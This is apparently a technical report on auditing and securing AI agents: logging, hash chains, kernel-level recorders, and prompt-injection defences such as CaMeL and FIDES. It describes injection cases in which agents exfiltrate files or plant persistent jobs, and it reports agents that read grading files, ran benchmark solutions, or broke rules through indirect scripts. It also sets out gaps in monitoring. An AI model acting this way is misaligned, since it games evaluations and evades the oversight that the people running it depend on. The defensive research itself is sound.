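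Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces, because their main purpose is to find slow or broken software. A sample is enough to measure response times but not to find out who approved a payment. A separate audit log should record every approval along with its trace identifier, so that an investigator can find the matching trace if it was kept.

### One click in three logs

Suppose the company has set all this up, and the Approve button sends a batch identifier, version, count and total. A click could leave these three entries, with the identifiers shortened:

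```
host      10:04:11.208  trace=7c1e  step=a1            user=u204
          source=widget  call=approve_batch  batch=B31  version=7
          count=240  total=18412.50

server    10:04:11.190  trace=7c1e  step=b2  parent=a1
          batch=B31  version=7  version_check=passed

database  10:04:11.260  trace=7c1e  step=c3  parent=b2
          account=expense-server  claims_changed=240
          status=ready->approved
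```

The host's entry shows that user u204 clicked a button in the widget, but not that anything changed. The server's entry shows that the batch was still current, but not whether a person or the model made the request. The database's entry shows that 240 claims changed status and attributes the change to a shared account. Joining the three entries by their trace identifier shows that a click by u204 approved 240 claims. If the database had changed only 238, an auditor would easily see that the number didn't match the host's count.

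By the clocks, the server handled the request 18 milliseconds before the host sent it. The `parent` values give the true order.

The database doesn't process MCP messages, so the expense server has to write the trace identifier there, for example in a column of the claims' change history. Developers easily forget this last link, and without it the auditor has to go back to matching records by time.

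Some approvals produce more entries than this. Since July 2026, a server that needs confirmation in the middle of a call returns a result marked `input_required`. The host asks the user, then resends the call with the answer. A gateway would log two calls to the approval tool, the first of which changed nothing, so an auditor who counts calls could count the approval twice.

A trace identifier helps an auditor find entries but doesn't prove that they belong together. Any program that handles a request can copy an identifier or invent one, and a faulty server might reuse one for an unrelated job. The auditor can also check that the batch number, count and total agree. The batch number may connect the click to the transcript as well. Now that sessions are gone, the MCP project recommends that a server return an explicit identifier of this kind, which the model includes in its later calls. If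 the tool that opened the widget returned the batch number, B31 also appears in the transcript.

### Storing large or private data by reference

None of the three entries contains the 240 rows. Copying them into each log would take up space and give everyone who can read the logs a view of employees' expenses. The server can instead put one copy in a restricted store and log a hash and a pointer:

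```
rows  sha256=9f2c...  size=61KB  stored_at=audit/B31/v7
```

The pointer is the address of the copy, and the hash is a fingerprint of the copy's contents, computed here with a standard function called SHA-256. Changing even one digit of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash. An auditor with permission retrieves the copy, computes its hash again and compares it with the recorded hash. If they match, the copy is what the server had when it made the entry.

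This also reduces the storage needed to record the context at every model call. If the travel policy stays in the context for fifty calls in a row, the harness can store it once and, for each call, log an ordered list of hashes for everything it sent. The same method can identify which version of the widget the user had open, if the host logs the hash of the widget's HTML.

A plain hash does not hide short or predictable data. If a log contains the hash of a single amount below $10,000, a laptop can find the amount in about a second by hashing all one million possible values in cents. The server should add a long random value to the data before hashing it and keep that value with the restricted copy.

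Two smaller mistakes can make a sound record look false. The first is hashing anything other than the exact bytes the server stores, because reordering a table's columns changes its hash. The second is pointing to the live claims table instead of a copy that nobody updates. The hash will then stop matching after the first correction, and the auditor will know that something changed but not what was there before.

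If the company later deletes the stored copy, the hash shows only that some data existed. How long to keep the copy and who may open it are separate decisions.

### Hash chains

Somebody with access to a log may be able to edit it. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing each entry's hash from the new event and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

H is the hash function, event i is the i-th entry, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the expense server logs four events.

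| i | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim 31 changes from $84 to $48 | h(1) = H(h(0), event 1) |
| 2 | Claim 112 changes from $190 to $19 | h(2) = H(h(1), event 2) |
| 3 | Claim 207 changes from $60 to $66 | h(3) = H(h(2), event 3) |
| 4 | User approves 240 claims | h(4) = H(h(3), event 4) |

If an administrator later changes the $19 in event 2, the stored h(2) no longer matches the event. Recomputing h(2) means the stored h(3), which depends on it, no longer matches either, and so on through the last event. Deleting event 2, inserting another event or swapping two events also causes a mismatch.

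But an administrator who can edit the whole log can recompute every hash after the change and leave a consistent chain. The administrator can also cut events off the end, because the first three entries form a valid chain without the fourth. The company can guard against this by giving the latest hash to somebody the administrator doesn't control. If its outside accountants received h(4) at 10:05, no rewritten log will produce the same value. Events logged after the last handover can still be altered undetected, so a company that sends a hash every hour leaves up to an hour of events unprotected.

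A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Suppose a fault stops the server from recording the change to claim 112. The chain then contains entries for claim 31, claim 207 and the approval, all with correct hashes. The server would have produced the same chain if the user had never touched claim 112, so no calculation on the chain can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, if Microsoft had chained Copilot's audit log, the chain would not have revealed the missing reads.

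Finding such an omission takes evidence from outside the chain. The host could number each widget call before sending it, and the server could log those numbers. If the server's log went from 17 to 19, the auditor would know to look for call 18. The database's change history would also work, since it would contain a change to claim 112 with no matching entry in the server's log. For most companies, a second log like this is more useful than a chain, because software faults probably cause more missing entries than administrators tampering with logs do. A company can add a chain later with little effort.

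### Signed receipts from tool servers

A transcript contains the harness's copy of each tool result, and whoever runs the harness could alter that copy. A signed receipt from the tool server would let an auditor check it. After each call, the server would record the time, the trace identifier, and hashes of the request and result. It would sign this record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the private key's holder had signed the record and that nobody had changed it since.

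MCP has no standard field for such a receipt. The core specification reserves metadata keys for tracing and for the server's name and version, but none for a signature. The server's name, like the client's, is unverified. A vendor can define an extension with its own key, but the receipt is useful only to hosts and auditors whose software can check it.

The benefit of a signed receipt depends mostly on who holds the signing key. If the same company runs the agent and the expense server, its administrators can probably sign whatever they like, and the receipt adds little to a hash chain with an outside copy. Receipts are more useful between companies. If the expense assistant orders a payment through an outside provider and the provider later denies having confirmed it, a signed receipt would be strong evidence against the provider. The company's software would have to sign its requests too,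 to settle disputes in which the provider says it acted on an order and the company denies sending one.

A valid receipt proves only what the server reported. A server that returned the wrong exchange rate can sign that wrong rate. A receipt for a completed approval doesn't prove that the database saved the change, and a receipt for a result doesn't prove that the model received it, because the harness may have shortened the result or passed it only to a program. A widget's direct fetches and a helper script's connections produce no receipts unless the sites they contact issue them. Finding that traffic requires records from the operating system or the network.

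Missing receipts are also hard to interpret. The server could number each customer's receipts, so that a jump from 41 to 43 would show that somebody had lost or removed one. This would expose a customer who hides a receipt, but not a server that handles a call without assigning it a number.

The work of running such a scheme is also easy to underestimate. Servers must protect their keys and replace them periodically, and an auditor checking a three-year-old receipt needs the public key from that period and some assurance that nobody had stolen the private key. A widget that constantly polls for data would generate many receipts that no one is likely to read. A company that wants receipts should start with payments and other changes at outside providers, where a dispute is plausible and the number of calls is small.

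## Recording what programs do below the level of a tool call

A single command in the transcript can run a program that opens hundreds of files, contacts outside sites and starts other programs. In the expense example, the helper script's request to the exchange-rate site was the only path that none of the four readers could see. The operating system handles every file and connection the script uses, so a recorder placed there can capture much of what the transcript leaves out.

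### One command, many actions

Bühler and colleagues describe a harmless example from their tests of AgentSpy, a tool that records agents at this level. An agent had to find the fabricated references in a bibliography, and it wrote a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a public registry of scholarly works. The transcript shows this as one action, while the operating system's record shows 35 connections to Crossref, or five per title. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to how many lookups a program made.

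The lower-level record can also show that something didn't happen. Later in the same run, the agent tried a script that searches Google Scholar, and the transcript holds the command and an error message. An auditor with only the transcript couldn't tell whether the script had sent anything before it failed. The lower-level record shows that the script contacted no host and opened none of the task's files.

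Agents can also break rules below the level of a tool call. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 38 rules from real projects' instructions to coding agents, such as running the tests before committing code, and had an agent produce 114 runs that broke them. Some runs broke the rule in a direct tool call, and others did so inside a script or through a helper file that looked innocent. Three kinds of check that examined only tool calls caught 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane's own check inside the operating system caught 77%. The methods did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks fell behind on indirect ones. The researchers chose to make two thirds of the violations indirect, so the 34–40% is not an estimate of how many violations these checks would catch in everyday work.

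### System calls and eBPF

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, `execve` starts a program, `openat` opens a file and `connect` opens a connection. A script makes the same calls whether the model ran it directly or another script started it.

If the expense assistant's helper script runs on one of the company's own machines, a simplified record of it might look like this:

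```
10:06:14.101  pid=4127  parent=4098  execve   python3 convert.py
10:06:14.160  pid=4127               openat   foreign_claims.csv  read
10:06:14.215  pid=4127               connect  203.0.113.20:443
10:06:14.390  pid=4127               openat   rates.json          write
```

The `pid` is the number the kernel gives to a running program, and `parent` is the program that started it. The record shows that the script opened the list of foreign-currency claims and then contacted an outside address. It doesn't show whether the request contained employees' names or only a currency code. The address is numerical, so the company needs a network log to find out which site it was.

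Linux has long had an audit system that can record such calls, but moving large numbers of events out of the kernel takes time. Many newer tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. According to the project's introduction, *eBPF Documentation*, these programs run whenever the kernel or an application passes a chosen point, such as a system call or a network event. They can discard irrelevant events in the kernel and pass on only the rest.

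Code running in the kernel could crash the whole machine, so Linux checks each eBPF program before loading it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier rejects any program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program has bounded control flow and accesses memory safely. This check protects the machine from a faulty recorder, but it doesn't stop an agent that has gained control of the kernel from tampering with the recorder.

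### AgentSight: matching actions to the model's replies

A list of system calls shows what a program did but not why. Writing a file looks the same whether the agent was following the user's request or instructions on a hostile web page. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried to supply the reasons by recording the agent's conversation with its model at the same time.

1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's network traffic. It copies each request before encryption and each reply after decryption.
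2. Another records the programs the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. It follows every child process and ignores the rest of the machine.
3. A matching program links each model reply to later system events by three clues. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.
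4. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

None of this requires changing the agent, so it works even on agents whose source code is secret. The project's page, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI among the agents it supports. Recording on the agent's own machine also works when model requests bypass a gateway. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four coding agents for 93 days and found that their gateway had recorded only 91 of 6,775 model requests. The others used subscription logins, which bypassed it.

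AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 2.9% on average. The slowdown was 3.4% for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project. The researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without it, so the differences between tasks may be due to chance.

The AgentSight paper presents three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second model correctly judged that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In another, an agent kept repeating a failing web search, and the second model traced the loop to an error in how the agent called the tool. In the third, the record showed six agents on one project waiting for each other and retrying because of locked files.

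The case studies show that the method can work, but they don't count wrong or missed matches. Time is probably the weakest clue, because when six agents work at once, several model replies can arrive within the same half second. Like Anthropic's monitor, the second model may be misled by false statements in the text it reads.

### AgentSpy: fixed rules in a small virtual machine

AgentSpy, which Bühler and colleagues published in October 2026, uses no language model in its analysis. It runs the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system, so the agent can't damage the host and every run starts from the same state. Recording begins after AgentSpy has installed the task's software and ends before it copies out the results. It logs when a program opens a file but not each later read, so the record doesn't show how much of the file the program used.

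For one of its two analyses, AgentSpy reduces each run to the commands the agent ran, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted, with a count for each. It then compares repeated runs of the same task. For hosts, the similarity of runs a and b is

similarity = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

where p_a(r) is the share of run a's connections that went to host r, and the sums cover every host in either run. If one run contacts Crossref 10 times and another database twice, and a second run contacts them 20 times and four times, the shares are equal and the similarity is 1. A third run that contacted only Crossref would score 5/7, or about 0.71, against either of them. AgentSpy does the same for commands and files and averages the three results.

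This measure is good at finding runs that took a different approach, but it can easily miss a single bad act. Suppose two runs each contact Crossref 165 times, and one of them also uploads a password file to an unknown host. Their host similarity is 165/167, or 0.99. To find the upload, a reviewer should read the list of hosts and not rely on the score.

The researchers tested this analysis on 77 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, running Codex three times per task with each of three models. Each task comes with tests that decide whether the agent succeeded, and with a skill, which is a folder of guidance and scripts for that kind of work. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than sets that included runs of another task. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose skill differed most.

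The more interesting results come from the 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed all three runs. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's report on each and looked for behaviour that the tests had not revealed.

| Model | Tasks passed in all three runs | Activity unrelated to the task | Of these, grading files read | Supplied guidance unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
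| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 21 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 88 | 16 (18%) | 6 (7%) | 15 (17%) |

A task counts here if any of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs may be much lower. The two readers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but some of their categories are broad. They counted a web search for the suspicious references as unrelated to checking the bibliography, which seems harsh. The last column includes agents that used part of a skill and ignored the rest. Some developers would consider this efficient in the bibliography task, where agents typically opened one or two of the skill's 14 files and still passed every test.

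Reading the grading files is harder to excuse. All six cases involved the same model, which in two tasks ran the benchmark's own scripted solution instead of working out the answer.

The experiment compares AgentSpy with tests of the result, not with reading the transcript. Some of what AgentSpy found was also visible in the transcript, including the web search, which the agent ran as an ordinary command. The readers also consulted the transcript when an agent's intent was unclear. The percentages therefore show how much the tests can miss, but not how much system calls add for someone who already reads transcripts carefully.

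The other analysis uses rules to detect forbidden acts: reading passwords and private keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges, and contacting hosts that aren't on an approved list. Each rule tests a single system call, so an alert can name the call and the program that made it.

The researchers tested the rules on one example from each of five categories of attack in which a skill directs the agent to run a harmful script. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those attacks. All four misses were backdoor attacks, in which the script altered a project setting inside the permitted workspace. The change would do harm only if the agent later published its work, so no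 single call broke a rule.

AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 50 runs, but only 32 of those runs had no attack, and these were repeats of just five tasks. A tool that raised false alarms in 9% of clean runs would have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 32. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different system, which traces system calls and blocks forbidden actions, on many more harmless runs. That system wrongly blocked 2.3% of them on one benchmark and 5.0% on another.

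Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but their test could have detected only a large one. They did ten runs per condition, and they calculated that detecting differences of the size they saw would take between 30 and 18,200. In eight of twelve comparisons, the typical run was faster with recording on, which must be chance, since recording can't speed up an agent.

### AgentLoupe: labels that outlast the agent

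An agent can arrange for code to run after the agent has finished. Suppose the expense assistant writes a script that fetches exchange rates and schedules it to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later the operating system's scheduler starts the script. AgentSight follows only the agent's descendants, so it misses a script that the scheduler started. AgentSpy's virtual machine has probably shut down by then.

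*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop around the start of October, handles this by attaching labels to the things the agent touches. Like AgentSight, it copies the agent's traffic with the model before encryption. For the exchange-rate script, the label would travel as follows.

1. The user's request goes to the model. AgentLoupe recognises a new prompt and gives it a number, say 17.
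2. The agent starts a program to write the script, and this program inherits label 17.
3. The program writes the script, and AgentLoupe attaches label 17 to the file.
4. An hour later, the scheduler opens the file and receives label 17.
5. The script runs with the label and contacts the exchange-rate site. The record of that connection also carries 17.

An auditor who finds the connection can look up its label, 17, and read the request that led to it. The label serves the same purpose as a trace identifier, but the programs involved don't have to copy it because AgentLoupe keeps it in the kernel.

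The evidence that this works is two case studies. In one, an agent followed an attacker's request to install a scheduled job that opened a connection to the attacker. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the later connection to the original request. In the other, an agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a project file that agents read, and an agent in a later session carried it out when that session's user made an ordinary request. The label on the file connected the two sessions.

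The researchers built both attacks themselves. A language model reviewed each record and rated it a serious threat, but the test included no harmless scheduled jobs for comparison, so the model might give the exchange-rate script the same rating. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a label wrongly or loses one. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks is plausible given its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

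They did compare the two tools' speed on the same machine, with five runs of each task.

| Task | Slowdown with AgentSight | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The slowdown was at most 8%, and most of it came from passing labels between programs and files. The negative figure suggests that differences of a percentage point or two may be noise. An 8% slowdown would hardly matter for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but it could matter on a busy server that runs many agents.

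Cui and colleagues ran more repeated tests of the same idea, labelling files and programs, but did not link the labels to the model's conversation. In all 120 runs, their tool, Agent-Warden, reconstructed a chain in which an agent's script wrote a file and an unrelated program later read it. The runs covered two ways of storing labels and two types of processor, and the tool slowed the work by between 0.2% and 3.5%. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the results show that the tool is consistent, but not how often it would make errors in ordinary work.

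Agent-Warden's labels disappear when the machine restarts, and the kernel may also drop them when memory runs short. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory too, so it presumably has the same problem unless something saves them to disk. This matters because an auditor would want to trace a job that waits for the next restart to run.

### Labels that spread too widely

A label means that an earlier request may have influenced something, and it can spread to things the request hardly affected. Suppose the expense assistant adds a line to a shared log file. A backup program reads that file overnight and receives the label, along with labels from hundreds of other files. If the backup program passes them all on, every file in the backup appears to come from every request made that day. The record is still technically correct, but it is too broad to be usable.

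System calls don't show what a program does with data in its own memory. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues have to assume that data may have passed between them, because otherwise they would miss real leaks. Their system blocked 74 harmless runs. In 17 of these, the agent had opened a sensitive file, often with a search command that opens every file in a folder, whether or not the agent uses the contents.

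Developers limit the spread of labels in different ways, each with a drawback. In ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues let labels accumulate without expiring, so that no history is lost, and clear them by starting a fresh process. AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt and links it to the old one. This keeps separate requests apart, but an investigator must then follow the links and decide which matter. AgentLoupe also lets users set labels to expire, but an expiry time of one day would lose the trail of a weekly job.

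Even precise labels wouldn't catch everything, because an agent that deliberately adds an error to a file it is allowed to edit makes the same system calls as one that corrects an error. A person or a model has to read the file to tell the difference.

### What these recorders cannot reach

All three recorders have to run on the machine they record. A company can't install one in the container where Claude runs its programs, in OpenAI's hosted runtime, or on another company's tool server, so it depends on what the operators of those systems log.

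Similarly, system-call recording misses widgets because they run in the user's browser. Even if the company recorded system calls on every employee's laptop, they would show only that the browser had contacted an exchange-rate site, not which tab or widget was responsible or which figures were on the screen.

Recording also has gaps on the company's own machines. Linux lets programs share memory, and a feature called io_uring lets them queue many operations without an ordinary system call for each. A recorder that watches only the usual read and write calls misses these transfers. Sistla and colleagues block both routes, while Cui and colleagues list io_uring and memory-mapped files among the activity their tool can't capture. A builder should find out how a recorder handles these routes before treating an absence of events as proof that nothing happened.

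Tools that copy traffic before encryption also have to find the right functions in each agent's software. AgentLoupe recognises prompts by searching for keywords in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a change in format could break the link to the model's conversation even while it kept recording files and connections. It also marks long messages that it could copy only in part.

### The privacy cost of reading decrypted traffic

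AgentSight and AgentLoupe copy everything the agent exchanges with its model to link actions to reasons. For the expense assistant, the copy could include all 240 receipts, which travel over the same connection. For a coding agent, it includes source code and perhaps passwords. The copy still lacks the model's full reasoning, which stays encrypted.

Both tools then send their records to a second language model. If an outside provider runs that model, the private text leaves the company again. To prevent this, the company could run the second model on its own machines, or skip that step and have staff search the records only when there is something to investigate.

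The recordings also reveal a lot about employees. Hou and colleagues warn that even simple counts, such as how often each developer's agent had to retry, could be used to rank or watch staff. They propose that developers opt in and be able to withdraw, and that reports cover groups large enough to hide individuals. They also propose that companies limit how long they keep raw transcripts and forbid using the counts to rank people.

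A company that only needs to know which files and hosts its agents use can avoid decrypted traffic, as AgentSpy does. It can get host names from a network log and do the most detailed recording on a test machine with invented expense claims. On the live system, the finance team could then log only the programs that start, the files they open and the hosts they contact. Even this smaller log needs restricted access, because file names and commands can contain employees' names and sometimes passwords.

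## Deciding what may stay hidden, and from whom

A log that kept everything would include every password and every employee's receipts, so a builder has to leave some things out. But the model, the user, the monitor and the auditor do different jobs, and data hidden from the model doesn't have to be hidden from the auditor, or vice versa. The expense assistant may have to read a medical receipt to decide whether the company's policy covers it, while an auditor checking approvals may only need to know that a receipt existed.

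### A procedure for each item of data

For each item, the builder can take the readers one at a time and ask what that reader has to do.

1. If a different value should change what the reader does, the reader needs the value.
2. If the reader only has to confirm that the system used the item, and used the right one, proof is enough. Proof here means a log entry that gives who used the item, when and for which call, with an identifier in place of the contents.
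3. If neither applies, the reader gets nothing.
4. If an auditor might need the value in a dispute, the builder keeps one restricted copy, logs a hash and a pointer to it, and records every time somebody opens it.
5. The builder then looks for side routes, such as error messages, screenshots and web addresses, that could carry the value to a reader who shouldn't have it.

For the expense assistant, the answers might look like this.

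| Item | Model | User | Monitor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password for the accounting system | Proof | Value | Proof | Proof |
| The 240 rows | Proof, with a count and total | Value | Proof | Value, on request |
| The user's three edits | Value | Value | Value | Value |
| The $500 approval limit | Value | Value | Value | Value |
| A medical receipt that the model must classify | Value | Value | Nothing | Proof, or the value in a dispute |

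The harness kept the approval limit from the model and the log, even though the limit isn't secret. Given the limit, the model could tell the user that a $620 claim needs someone else's approval, and a monitor could recognise a breach.

### Passwords and other secrets

A password is the easiest case, because nobody who reads the record needs its value. The model only needs the login to work, and the auditor only needs to know whose account the server used. Builders still leave secrets exposed. NHIMG, a training site on the credentials that software uses, cites a count of 24,008 unique secrets found in MCP configuration files in 2025.

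MCP lets a tool server ask the user for input in the middle of a call, which the standard calls elicitation. In form mode, the host displays the form and relays the answers to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from requesting passwords, access tokens or payment credentials in this mode. Servers must use URL mode for those, which takes the user to a separate web page. The standard added URL mode in November 2025. If the expense server needed access to the company's card provider, the sequence would be as follows.

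1. The model calls a tool, and the server replies that it needs input, giving a web address and a reason.
2. The host shows the user the full address and asks for consent. It may not fetch the page beforehand.
3. The host opens the page in a way that lets neither the host nor the model inspect it, and the user signs in there.
4. The server stores the resulting access token under the user's identity and never sends it to the host.
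5. The host repeats the call. The server checks whether the sign-in has finished, then either completes the call or asks again.

The word `accept` in the host's log means that the user agreed to open the page, not that they signed in. An earlier version of the standard had a separate notice for completion, but the July 2026 changelog records its removal. Only the server's log can show whether the sign-in happened.

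That log should also show who signed in. Somebody could start the process, send the link to a colleague and get the colleague's card account attached to the sender's session. The standard therefore requires the server to check that the person who opens the page is the one who made the request. An entry with both identities and the time lets the auditor prove that they matched without seeing the secret.

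The Agent Client Protocol has a similar rule. If the user's application can't open such a page, the agent must not fall back to an ordinary form. It has to find another safe method or fail.

Browser agents also encounter login pages on sites that don't support MCP. ChatGPT's agent pauses at such a page and asks the user to take over its virtual browser. OpenAI says it captures no screenshots while the user has control, which hides the password but also anything else the user does. If the user signs in, corrects the bank details on an invoice and hands the browser back, the record shows the page only before and after the change, and an auditor could easily attribute the change to the agent. The host should at least log when each handover began and ended, and which page was open.

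In August 2026 OpenAI added a narrower method for entering passwords to its cloud browser. As Notebookcheck describes it, the agent stops and shows a form, the user types the username and password, and these go straight to the remote browser. Before the form appears, a separate model checks where the data is going and whether the page looks like a phishing site. OpenAI says that the agent's model doesn't see the credentials and that OpenAI neither stores them nor trains on them. Much less goes unrecorded this way than when the user takes control of the page.

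But the browser stays signed in afterwards, so the agent can do whatever the account allows until the session ends. Hiding the password stops the agent from leaking it but doesn't limit how the agent uses the account, which is what an auditor will ask about.

A password manager can also supply the credentials: AIChief (2025) describes a 1Password feature that injects them when an agent needs to log in, so the agent doesn't need to store a password. All these assurances come from the companies themselves, and customers can't use their own logs to confirm what a provider's servers discarded.

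### Keeping hostile text from the planner

A builder hides a password to protect the password itself, but may also have to hide an email or a receipt to protect the model's decisions from prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in the data.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the software stores the email as `$VAR1`, the quarantined model summarises it, and the software stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display `$VAR2`, without having read the email or the summary.

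Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and hostile text can still trick the user once it reaches the screen.

It also has a flaw that Willison missed and Google DeepMind found two years later. An attacker can no longer choose the assistant's actions, but can still choose the data used in them. DeepMind designed CaMeL to address this. Willison (2025) explains it with an email task much like this one in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

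### One email task in CaMeL

The user types, "Find Bob's address in my last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting." The planning model receives that request but not the email, and writes a short program.

```
mail    = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's address", mail, type=email_address)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="A reminder about our meeting")
```

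CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of Python. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.

| Value | Contents | Origin | Can the planning model read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mail` | The email's text | Whoever wrote the email | No |
| `address` | bob@example.com | `mail`, and so whoever wrote the email | No |
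| Subject and body | The reminder | The user's request | Yes, because it wrote them |

Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy. Suppose the policy requires the user's approval for `send_email` unless the recipient's address is on the user's trusted list. If Bob's address is on the list, the reminder is sent without a prompt.

Suppose the email says that Bob's new address is bob@attacker.example. The quarantined model may return that address, which is still a valid email address. Under the 2023 pattern, the assistant would then send the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL can't detect that the address is false either, but it does detect that the address came from the email and isn't on the trusted list, so it prompts the user. A misdirected reminder does little harm, but the same check would apply if the user had asked the assistant to attach a contract.

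The design can also keep the email from the planning model's provider. Extracting an address is easy, so a small quarantined model could do it on the user's machine.

Somebody has to write the policies and keep them current, and users have to answer the approval prompts. DeepMind's paper acknowledges both burdens. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous prompts, so a design that relies on the user's approval is only as good as the information in the prompt. A user has a fair chance of spotting the danger in "Send to bob@attacker.example, an address found in an email?" but not in "Allow send_email?"

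### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES a few weeks after CaMeL. FIDES gives every piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything derived from two sources is open only to people who could read both.

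Microsoft's *Information-flow control* has an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another, from Marco, asks about them. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go.

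CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, whereas FIDES lets its planner choose one step at a time. FIDES hides a value behind a variable only when the value's label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context. The planner may open the variable, but its context then takes on the stricter label, and the policy blocks sensitive actions from that point. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a fixed question about the hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting, because a yes or no gives an attacker very little room for instructions.

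The labels don't cover everything an action reveals. If the expense assistant emailed a manager only when a claim was medical, the email's existence would reveal the secret even if its text didn't. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately doesn't track such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them would rule out too much ordinary work.

### What the protection costs

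Most of these systems were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts where attackers plant instructions. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a plain agent and none on FIDES. But hiding text isn't enough by itself. When they turned off FIDES's policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open hidden text and continue working.

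The table adds two results from 2026. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL to compare it with a rival system. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a planner that writes its whole plan first and later receives only descriptions of stored results.

| Date | Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | FIDES | 0 | 41% to 59%, depending on the type of account | 70% to 99% for a plain agent without checks |
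| June 2026 | CaMeL, adapted | 0 of 629 | 30% | 61% for SecureClaw |
| August 2026 | SPA | 0% | 29% | 53% for SPA without label checks |

The rows aren't comparable, because the models and policies differ, and the adapted code may understate CaMeL's performance. Within each row, though, the loss is large. Girrens and Wang trace most of SPA's loss to legitimate tasks in which an action has to depend on outside data, such as paying an invoice, where the account number always comes from the person who wants the money.

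Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons unfairly favor the plain agent, because in real products it has to ask the user before every consequential action. They therefore counted the tasks each agent finished without any approvals. With o3-mini, a plain agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

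Their objection is sound, but one way Prudentia reduces approvals deserves caution. It lets the user vouch for a piece of data once, so an email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten, and one careless approval can release ten actions. The researchers report no successful attacks partly because they assume that a human would review and stop a bad request, and Anthropic's test gives little support for that assumption.

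Newer work extends the idea to agents that run shell commands and to teams of agents. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to track the files that a shell command reads, and holds the command's changes in a separate layer until they pass the policy. On a command-line benchmark, it made 22.5 times fewer approval requests per completed task than a loosely configured sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety, but it completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to teams of agents. Protecting each agent separately caused a substantial drop in completed tasks, and extending the protection across the team generally caused a further, smaller drop.

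### What the planner can no longer notice

A planner that never reads an email can't follow a hostile instruction in it, but it also can't detect that something is wrong, which a model that reads the email might do.

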